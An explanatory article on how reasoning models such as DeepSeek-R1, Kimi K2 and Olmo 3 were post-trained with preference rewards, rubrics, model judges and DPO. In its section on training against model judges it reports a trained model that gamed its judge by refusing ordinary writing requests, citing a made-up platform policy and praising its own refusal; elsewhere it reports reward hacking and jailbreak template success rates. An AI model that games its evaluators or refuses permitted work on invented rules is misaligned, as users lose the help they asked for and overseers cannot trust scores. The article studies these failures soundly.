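The cold start shaped the chain of thought to suit people's preferences well before training used any preference reward. DeepSeek says it did this mainly for the product, since users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like someone thinking aloud. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says the vivid reasoning mostly reflects the company's engineering.

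*DeepSeek-R1* includes scores for the model after each stage. In the table below, IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, prefers the model's answers to those of a baseline model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% | 1444 |
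| After cold start | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% | 1534 |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% | 1687 |
| After second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% | 1746 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% | 2029 |

The cold start made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, a drop DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. The next two stages recovered those points. The largest gain on AlpacaEval came in the last stage, the only one with preference rewards.

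The fine-tuning set for stage 3 contains 804,745 samples. Math accounts for 395,285 of them, code for 211,129, general tasks for 177,812, and logic and science for about 10,000 each. A program could not check every reasoning answer, so for some problems DeepSeek-V3 compared the model's answer with a reference answer. For the general tasks, DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. It also had V3 write a chain of thought for some of these tasks, and annotators verified the outputs.

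For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek lists the following prompts:

| Subject | Prompts | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 26,000 | match with the known answer |
| Code | 17,000 | software tests |
| Science | 22,000 | correct option in a multiple-choice question |
| Logic | 15,000 | match with the known answer |
| General | 66,000 | reward models |

The accompanying text adds 8,000 bug-fixing problems and 12,000 questions about harmful requests. The math set leaves out proofs.

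These counts are hard to reconcile with the rest of the recipe. R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or 332,800 questions, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a set of about 208,000 questions, more than twice the 88,000 checkable ones DeepSeek lists. The table may describe only R1's data, or only part of the data for either model, so a group trying to repeat the training would have to guess.

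### A preference reward fitted to a model's judgments

For general requests, DeepSeek trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, "to capture human preferences".

DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose chat model, made the comparisons used to train the helpfulness model. For each pair of responses, DeepSeek prompted V3 to write its own answer first and then judge which response was more helpful, relevant and concise. V3 could rate either response as significantly or slightly better, or call a tie. It judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order so that any bias towards the first or second position would tend to cancel out.

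DeepSeek averaged V3's four verdicts on each pair and kept the pair only if the difference in score was greater than 1. If the verdicts were scored as +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, a pair with verdicts of +2, +2, +1 and +1 would average 1.5 and be kept. A pair with four verdicts of +1, or "slightly better", would average exactly 1 and be dropped, even though the verdicts agreed. On such a scale, the reward model would be trained mostly on pairs in which one response was clearly preferred. DeepSeek also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses similar overall, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long answers. The final dataset had 66,000 pairs.

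DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 responses, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. The model scores one response at a time instead of comparing two. DeepSeek does not say whether people or a model assigned the labels.

The number 66,000 refers to two different things in the recipe. The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs. R1 also answered the 66,000 general prompts in the table above during reinforcement learning, and the reward model then scored its answers. The two sets may well share their questions, since the data table gives "ranked responses" as the output for the general prompts.

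The helpfulness model assessed only R1's final answer, because DeepSeek wanted to judge how useful the response was to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model also assessed the chain of thought, where harmful content can appear even if the final answer is harmless. Even so, on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, R1 without an outside filter scored 58.0 for safety when evaluators saw only its final answers and 35.0 when they also saw the reasoning. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak results on this test to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. On five other safety tests, hiding the reasoning made little difference.

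The helpfulness reward therefore reflects DeepSeek-V3's judgments under DeepSeek's instructions. No person chose between the responses in the 66,000 pairs. People influenced the reward indirectly, by writing those instructions and through V3's earlier training. They also supplied questions, which came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data.

Using a model as the judge also complicates the evidence that the preference stage worked. DeepSeek took the format of V3's judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses a model to compare answers. R1's Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the final stage, but some of that gain may have come from being trained to score well with a judge model given similar instructions. Votes by people are more persuasive evidence. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between anonymous models, R1 tied for first with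 o1 and an experimental Gemini model on 24 January 2025 in the ranking that corrects for length and formatting. However, that result is for the finished model, so it doesn't show how much the preference stage contributed.

### Why the preference reward came last

DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage. It had found that longer training against the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. The supplement shows a training run in which the helpfulness model's score kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

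Codeforces is a useful check because it tests code by running it, so the reward model's scores cannot affect the result. But the evidence is only one curve on one benchmark. It does not show whether people also liked the responses less, and some of the decline could come from training on general requests instead of code. DeepSeek does not compare 400 steps with other numbers, so the choice looks like a practical compromise. The short exposure to the reward model did no visible damage in the end, as R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029 over the whole stage, most of which went to checkable problems.

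For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek uses supervised examples created with human annotators and limits reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. The paper says that using pure reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing remains an open challenge.

One reward served readers' preferences without a learned judge. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

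language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The language consistency reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the question's language. If a question is in English and 900 of the 1,000 words are English, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, math scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people find the output easier to read. The experiment does not show how large the loss was for R1, a model almost 100 times the size.

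### What peer review added

The revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared on 17 September 2025. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the referees, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it was trained on and its safety.

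The supplement also gave the cost of training for the first time. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips, in 64 groups of 8. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours, and training R1 took about 80.

| Item | GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 total is a fair estimate of the computing cost of the successful post-training runs, based on an assumed rental price. It excludes the base model (roughly $6 million), preparatory experiments on smaller models, and the pay of researchers and annotators, so a group starting from nothing would need far more.

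In DeepSeek's safety tests, R1 was more vulnerable to jailbreaks than o1. DeepSeek combined its test questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The share of unsafe responses rose from 25.2% to 85.9% for R1 and from 9.0% to 12.1% for o1. With the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, R1's share fell to 4.3%, but people who download the weights have to build their own filter to get that protection.

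Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face who also reviewed the paper, called the review "a very welcome precedent". He told Scientific American that without such openness it is very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks. Kambhampati said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve its methods.

### What DeepSeek did not release

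DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, along with code for running them. It did not publish the training data with the paper. In an expanded version of the paper, DeepSeek says that the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data are available "at xxx", a placeholder for an address, and that reviewers received the data as an attachment. DeepSeek does not list the two reward models or the training code among the released items. Outsiders can therefore read how DeepSeek-V3 judged the 66,000 pairs but cannot check whether its judgments were good.

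The fine-tuning data are valuable by themselves. DeepSeek used its 800,000 samples to train the six smaller models, built on open models from Alibaba and Meta. The version based on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Anyone with the samples could probably have produced a strong small model without reinforcement learning. Other groups had to generate their own samples, which the release of R1's weights at least made possible.

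The missing data also leave a dispute unresolved. In January 2025, media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. It acknowledged that V3-Base was trained on web pages, some containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included those answers on purpose.

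To support its denial, DeepSeek reported an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1, so its pre-training data could not have contained o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. This is good evidence that the method works without copied reasoning, but it cannot show what R1 was trained on. Tunstall could not be completely sure, but replication attempts by other labs suggested to him that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's outputs. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's denial as convincing as any publication could make it.

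The question has since come up again about newer models. In October 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) carried a Reuters story on a report that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 had benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra. V4.1-Flash-1017 came out 21 months after R1, so the allegation is weak evidence of how DeepSeek trained R1.

A later critique in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* argues that the peer reviewers should have demanded more. Its author explains the main objections in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The supplement gives counts for the math problems and code, but key information is missing about the data's sources, collection, biases and copyright status. The safety tests are static, whereas real attackers adapt. The paper also does not discuss who is responsible when the model produces harmful content.

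The criticism of the data is largely right, although the supplement does give some sources. It lists 5,151 programming problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, another contest site, and gives GitHub as the source of the bug-fixing tasks. It describes the 26,000 math prompts only as exam questions and competition problems. The jailbreak tests partly address the point about attackers, but a fixed list of templates doesn't test the model against people who change their approach when one fails. Regulators could reasonably ask who is responsible for harmful output, but the answer would not help anyone reproduce or test the training.

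DeepSeek has continued to publish reports with its models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) accompanies open weights and outlines how DeepSeek trained specialist models and merged them into one. Each specialist went through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. A single model then learned from all of them by writing its own responses and matching the specialists' probabilities for each token. According to the introduction, reward models "tailored to specific success criteria" guide the specialists' training. That description could cover anything from tests of code to a model's judgment of an essay.

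The V4 report describes this pipeline in about five pages, while the R1 supplement has 15 pages on data alone. Page counts are a crude measure, since R1's pages include full sample solutions and prompts, but those samples and prompts show outsiders how DeepSeek made its preference data.

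## Kimi K2: rubrics and model judges for tasks without a checkable answer

DeepSeek confined R1's preference rewards to the last 400 steps because longer training risked reward hacking. In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI took a different approach with Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. K2 judged its own responses against written rubrics, and Moonshot kept updating the judge using K2's attempts at checkable problems. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the method and includes some of the rubrics. The first version of K2 answers without a long chain of thought, so it is not a reasoning model in the strict sense, but Moonshot later built K2 Thinking and K2.5 on the same foundation.

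### How K2 ranks its own responses

Moonshot calls the method a self-critique rubric reward. It works as follows:

1. During supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot trains K2 on public and in-house preference data so that it can act as a critic.
2. In reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to a general request, such as a request for advice or a story.
3. K2, now acting as the critic, compares the responses in pairs against the rubrics and ranks them.
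4. The ranking becomes a reward, and an update makes the better responses more likely.
5. K2 also attempts problems that a program can check, and these attempts are used to update the critic.

Moonshot does not explain how a ranking becomes a reward. One simple rule is to make each response's reward the share of the other responses it beats, as researchers at Meta and Yale do in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. If K2 wrote four responses and the critic ranked them without ties, this rule would give rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which average 0.5.

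K2's training then minimises the average of this quantity over the responses:

(r − r̄ − τ × log(π / π_old))²

Here r is a response's reward, r̄ is the average reward for the same request, π is the response's current probability, π_old is its probability when the model generated it, and τ is a constant that keeps the updates small. The quantity is zero when log(π / π_old) equals (r − r̄) / τ. If τ were 1, the update would push the best of the four responses toward being about 1.65 times as likely as before, and the worst toward about 0.61 times as likely.

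The last step, which is the most unusual, trains the critic on problems with checkable answers. Suppose K2 writes eight solutions to a math problem and a program finds that three are right. If the critic ranks a wrong solution above a right one, training can correct that mistake. Moonshot argues that this also improves the critic's judgment on subjective tasks. The Kimi launch page gives a research report as a typical task without a checkable answer, and the argument is plausible there because a report can contain errors of fact and logic. It is less plausible for a condolence letter, since practice at spotting wrong algebra is unlikely to help a critic recognise a tactless sentence. Moonshot reports no experiment in which it left the critic unchanged, so nobody outside the company knows how much this step contributes.

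### K2's rubrics and the people behind them

The critic uses three groups of rubrics. The core rubrics describe the general character Moonshot wants: clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and a grounded tone without flattery. Moonshot added two prescriptive rubrics to prevent reward hacking. Under these, a response must not open by praising the user or the question, and must not explain why it is a good response. Moonshot's data team wrote the third group for particular kinds of instruction, and the report's appendix of rubrics omits them.

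Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory, but K2 may also weigh rubrics against its "internal priors". So even someone with every rubric could not work out exactly how K2 would rank two responses.

Moonshot acknowledges that the published rubrics may favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous, so K2 is likely to overstate its confidence. The rubrics reward a single clear choice when the user asks for one, and Moonshot says the prescriptive rules forbid hedges such as "I might be wrong". Neither of the two listed rules mentions hedging, so either the list is incomplete or the critic applies the ban on self-assessment broadly enough to cover hedges. Penalising doubt could cause harm when someone asks whether two medicines are safe together. Moonshot suggests handling uncertainty with more nuance in future versions but does not measure how often K2 is overconfident.

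People wrote rubrics and complex instructions for K2's training, annotated math and science questions, and compiled the first set of harmful requests for safety training. Human and model judges filtered the fine-tuning examples. Moonshot also selected high-quality samples by hand and kept training K2 on them during reinforcement learning so that it would not forget them. But K2 itself ranked its responses to general requests. People's choices between responses could have entered training only through the preference data from the first step, and Moonshot does not say how large those datasets are or how many of the choices in them were made by people.

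On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall on Chatbot Arena and first among open models, based on more than 3,000 human votes. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, which a model judges, K2 won 85.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next-best model in Moonshot's comparison, won 72.8%. Neither the ranking nor the win rate isolates the effect of the self-critique reward.

Moonshot later extended its model judges to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished documents or designs, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The judges' scores supplement checks run by a program. The criteria include helpfulness, the right level of detail and the visual quality of what the agent makes. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so that the model cannot succeed by exploiting a single one. *Kimi K2.5* names the qualities the judges look for but does not give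 the wording of the rubrics or any weights. The judges follow "Kimi's internal value criteria", which suggests a product standard more than a survey of what users prefer. Moonshot's next model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, also went through reinforcement learning on general tasks, according to the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026).

### A worked rubric for a condolence letter

Many developers have the judge check each criterion separately instead of comparing responses. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) use a common scoring rule for this in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. The rule comes from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations:

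score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a response loses points for meeting them. The table shows the rule applied to an invented rubric for the earlier request to write to a colleague whose father has died.

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses sorrow at the father's death | +3 | met | met |
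| Offers specific practical help | +3 | met | not met |
| Includes a personal memory of the father | +4 | not met | not met |
| Suggests that the death was for the best | −5 | not met | met |
| **Score** | | **6 / 10 = 0.6** | **−2 / 10 = −0.2** |

The sender of letter A says how sorry they are and offers to take over the colleague's Thursday presentation. The sender of letter B also says they are sorry, but adds that the father is in a better place and ends with "let me know if I can do anything". Most people would probably agree with the ranking.

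The easiest way for the model to raise letter A's score is to invent a memory of the father, since the request contains none. It can add a sentence about how proudly he spoke of his daughter at the summer party. The letter then meets every positive criterion and scores 1.0, but it is worse, because the sender has to notice the invention and delete it before the colleague reads it. A fifth criterion could penalise invented details, but only if someone thought to add it. K2's rules against praise and self-justification look like they were added to fix similar problems.

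### Training against model judges

Rubric rewards can help. Plesner and colleagues cite *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced this kind of training on synthetic medical data and improved scores on HealthBench. They also cite a study by Viswanathan and colleagues in which weighted checklists worked better than reward models. But HealthBench relies on a model to grade the answers, and two later studies examined how well such judges work in training.

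In March 2026, the Meta and Yale researchers tested what happens when a model trains against a judge for a long time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as the reference judge and scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller judges, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers trained three small chat models against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps, then had the reference judge score the chat models' responses to 1,000 new requests.

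The judges that gave immediate scores failed at every size. Most of the chat models eventually earned close to the full 9 points from their own judge, but their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it.

Models trained against the reasoning judges scored higher and higher with the reference judge, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. But one of them, based on Llama 3.1 8B, refused the task and praised its own refusal in all of the more than 100 responses that the researchers inspected. For example, when a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed, the model refused, citing a made-up platform policy against writing text. It then wrote a marker to signal that its response was over and described the refusal as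 correct.

The trick also worked on judges that were not used in training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and behind only o3 among the models listed. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to describe the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. K2's rule against explaining why a response is good targets part of this strategy, but these failures suggest that a written rule may not be enough. They also make K2's 85.0% score on Arena-Hard less informative than the votes it received from people, though nothing suggests that K2 used such tricks.

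The usual test of a judge measures its agreement with a reference on a fixed set of responses, and this test gave little warning. The table shows four of the trained judges, with agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference scores of models trained against it |
|---|---|---|
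| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | rose, through the trick |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | fell |

The reference judge wrote the rubrics in the second row for each request. They gave that judge the highest agreement of the four, but models still learned to exploit it. The reasoning judge in the third row was trained on the reference judge's chains of thought. It probably learned that judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so models that fooled one could also fool the other.

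### Why cheap judges did well in another study

Plesner and colleagues reached a more encouraging result in September 2026. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using rubrics and the kind of scoring rule described above. They chose 12 of 52 candidate models as judges, though some runs did not finish. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded the trained models.

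The best-value judge was Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model from Google. Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 against it produced, on average, 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each setting. Grading 1,000 responses in a sample of HealthBench tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, so another developer could not count on identifying such a good-value judge in advance. An even cheaper choice of judge produced 82% of the improvement on average, but only 46% on the full medical test.

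Agreement with the reference judges again only imperfectly predicted how well the trained model would score. On the medical questions, gpt-oss-20b agreed with the reference judges more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained against it scored 0.37, while the one trained against Grok scored 0.46. The smallest Qwen3 model ended well below its starting score when trained against LFM2 24B, a very weak judge.

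One failure is directly relevant to K2's method. When Qwen3 8B judged a model trained from Qwen3 8B, training collapsed and the trained model scored below the untrained one. Yet on the hard medical questions, Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges about as well as Gemma 4 26B did. A judge may be especially bad at seeing faults that it shares with the model it judges. This test used a single small model and did not update the judge, so it is only a reason for caution about self-judging, not evidence that K2's larger, regularly updated critic failed.

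The two studies most likely disagree because they trained for different lengths of time. Plesner and colleagues planned 101 steps per run, whereas the trick in the Meta and Yale study became highly effective only after 700 or more. Plesner and colleagues also did not test specifically for reward hacking. A model could have been starting to exploit Gemma when training stopped.

The judges' tasks also differed. Plesner's judges answered yes or no to narrow questions, such as whether a response mentions a particular symptom. It is harder to mislead a judge about one fact than about overall quality. The judges in the March study gave one overall score, even when they had rubrics, and had been trained to imitate a single reference judge. Plesner's were general-purpose models that three reference judges from different companies then checked.

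It also matters whether a judge's errors are random or consistent. Plesner and colleagues describe earlier work that randomly reversed up to 20% of the verdicts from software tests, and the trained model's score fell by only about one point. Random errors favour no particular kind of answer, so they largely cancel out over thousands of attempts. A judge that accepts every invented policy makes the same mistake each time, and reinforcement learning trains the model to exploit it. A judge that is cheap to run therefore seems a reasonable choice for a short run with narrow criteria. For longer runs, developers need people to read samples of the responses, because another model judge may make the same mistake.

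### Human preferences as written criteria

For general requests, K2's human preference feedback mostly took the form of criteria that people wrote and a model applied, rather than rankings by contractors, as in InstructGPT. R1's judge also used written instructions, and Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's specifications set out criteria on a much larger scale.

Rubrics give the few people who write them a great deal of influence. A single sentence against hedging can affect every ranking the critic makes, whereas a contractor's choice affects only one pair among tens of thousands. Rubrics are also far easier for outsiders to examine than a large file of comparisons. Anyone who reads K2's rubrics can predict that the model may sound too sure of itself, and then test for it. An outsider would need the rubrics' wording and weights, the identity of the judge, and some idea of who wrote the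 rubrics. Moonshot published its five general rubrics but withheld those its data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction, which are the most likely to contain its rules for medical or legal advice.

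## Olmo 3: a reasoning model released with its training data

DeepSeek published R1's recipe without its data, and Moonshot withheld some of K2's rubrics. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released far more with Olmo 3, a family of models from November 2025. Anyone can download its pre-training text, post-training data and code, along with checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each major stage of training. The reasoning models, Olmo 3 Think, have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Their preference data are public and consist of 200,000 pairs of responses, in which the "preferred" response always came from the larger of two models.

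### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

Olmo 3's post-training builds on Tülu 3, which Ai2 released in November 2024 to narrow the gap between open and closed post-training. Ai2 published the data and code, and *Tulu 3* (2024) describes what had failed. Tülu 3 used supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Olmo 3 keeps that order.

The two projects differ in how they made preference pairs. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Ai2 collected 271,000 prompts and had strong models answer them. GPT-4o scored the answers, and Ai2 paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scoring cost about $10,000.

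Tülu 3 was also only partly open, because it started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pre-training data are not public. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) excludes a related search model, DR Tulu, from its list of fully open models for a similar reason. Ai2 had been releasing its own base models with public data since February 2024, and Olmo 3 combines such a base with a reasoning recipe. Nathan Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3 who wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls in *Farewell Ai2* (Interconnects) that the team had hoped to release it by June or July 2025. He thinks the team reacted too slowly to reasoning models, given how similar its work on Tülu 3 had been.

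### The three stages and what each added

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list the source of every post-training dataset. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the stages were:

| Stage | Amount of data | Main source of responses | Basis for selection or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | filters, including software tests |
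| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | size of the model |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | Olmo itself | programs, and a model judge for chat |

A third of the fine-tuning examples are math solutions from one public dataset. It has 16 solutions to each problem, so these 753,000 examples cover only about 47,000 problems. For much of the code, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 programs per prompt, and Ai2 kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. QwQ, like Qwen3, is an open-weight model from Alibaba. DeepSeek-R1 answered the chat and safety prompts. Many of the chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

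The reinforcement learning set has 30,186 math problems, 30,186 requests with precise instructions, 23,110 coding problems and 21,387 chat prompts. Programs score the responses to the math, coding and instruction prompts. For chat, Qwen3 32B scores each response from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. The algorithm is a variant of GRPO with no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

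Ai2 released the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result in December 2025 as Olmo 3.1 Think. The table shows how scores changed. LiveCodeBench tests programming, IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and GPQA tests difficult science questions.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen3 32B |
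|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |

Preference training helped most with code and with AlpacaEval, which uses a model to judge chat responses. Reinforcement learning helped most with instruction following, partly because Ai2 trained on constraints from IFBench's companion training set. Olmo 3's large lead over Qwen3 on IFBench is therefore weak evidence of general ability.

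By the end of the longer run, Olmo's AlpacaEval score had fallen back to its level before preference training, even though a fifth of the prompts were chat requests scored by a judge. DeepSeek applied R1's preference reward at the very end of training, and R1's AlpacaEval score jumped in that stage. Neither developer tested the effect of the order separately, but Olmo's scores suggest that long training on mostly checkable problems can undo what a model learned from preferences.

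Ai2 tested whether the preference stage improved the model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the average over ten benchmarks was 70.1 after fine-tuning alone. Adding only reinforcement learning raised it to 71.9, adding only preference training to 72.7, and adding both to 74.1. These figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

### Direct preference optimization

For the second stage, Ai2 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the RLHF objective, in which a response counts for its reward r minus β times its drift from the reference model. For any reward, the model that maximises this objective is

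π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of responses with high rewards. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible response to the prompt, which is impractical. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

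The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), and it cancels. Putting what remains into the usual reward model loss gives

loss = −log sigmoid(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1, the difference is 0, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some updates, the model is 8 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response and one-eighth as likely to write the rejected one. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.08, so the difference is 0.1 × (2.08 + 2.08), or 0.42. The sigmoid of 0.42 is 0.60, so the loss falls to 0.51. The pair also has less influence on the next update, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks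 wrongly.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. If the chosen response became half as likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely, the loss would still fall to 0.52. DPO can therefore make a model less likely to write the responses it is supposed to prefer.

DPO takes less compute than RLHF because the model doesn't have to write new responses during training. But a fixed set of preference pairs cannot correct faults that appear only as the model changes, whereas a reward model can at least score the new responses.

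### Pairs made from a stronger and a weaker model

Olmo 3 Think's developers labeled responses "chosen" or "rejected" according to which model wrote them. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected one. This method comes from Geng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Olmo 3. Their "delta learning hypothesis" is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than what it already writes.

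Geng and colleagues first tested this by counting bold section headings. A small Llama model used an average of 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. But when they used DPO to teach it to prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it. The model had learned the direction of the difference and gone far beyond both examples. This is useful when the difference is better reasoning, but DPO will also amplify accidental differences.

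For a more realistic test, they took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after its fine-tuning stage and kept the original prompts, but replaced the preference pairs with new ones in which Qwen2.5 3B wrote the chosen response and Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one.

| Training | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after fine-tuning | 57.2 |
| With Tülu 3's original pairs, scored by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
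| With pairs from Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B | 63.4 |

The trained model scored well above Qwen2.5 3B, which supplied its "good" examples and averaged 57.5. GPT-4o's judgments of the new pairs matched the size rule 80.5% of the time. Training on those judgments instead gave an average of 62.9, so changing the disputed fifth of the labels brought no overall benefit.

Bigger models do not always produce better preference pairs. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer responses from Qwen2.5 72B over those from the 32B or 14B version. The probabilities it assigned to both the preferred and the rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

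Ai2's test on Olmo is less extreme than the Tülu experiment because Qwen3 32B was much stronger than Olmo, averaging 83.2 on ten benchmarks compared with 70.3 for a development version of Olmo 3 7B. Yet further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered Olmo's average to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with those of the 0.6B model, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. This is good evidence that the contrast between paired responses matters, but it does not show that weak examples would have been enough to improve Olmo.

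Neither people nor a model judge compared the responses in these 200,000 pairs. People wrote many of the prompts, and Ai2's researchers chose the rule, the mix of subjects and the final checkpoint. Human preferences may also have shaped Qwen3's responses through its training, but Alibaba has not released the training data.

The clearest effect of human preference in the project is on a different model, Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of thought. Its preference pairs came from the size rule and GPT-4.1's judgments, both of which favoured long responses. In informal "vibe tests", the researchers almost always preferred a more concise version, so they limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected chat responses to 100 tokens and accepted lower math scores at that stage.

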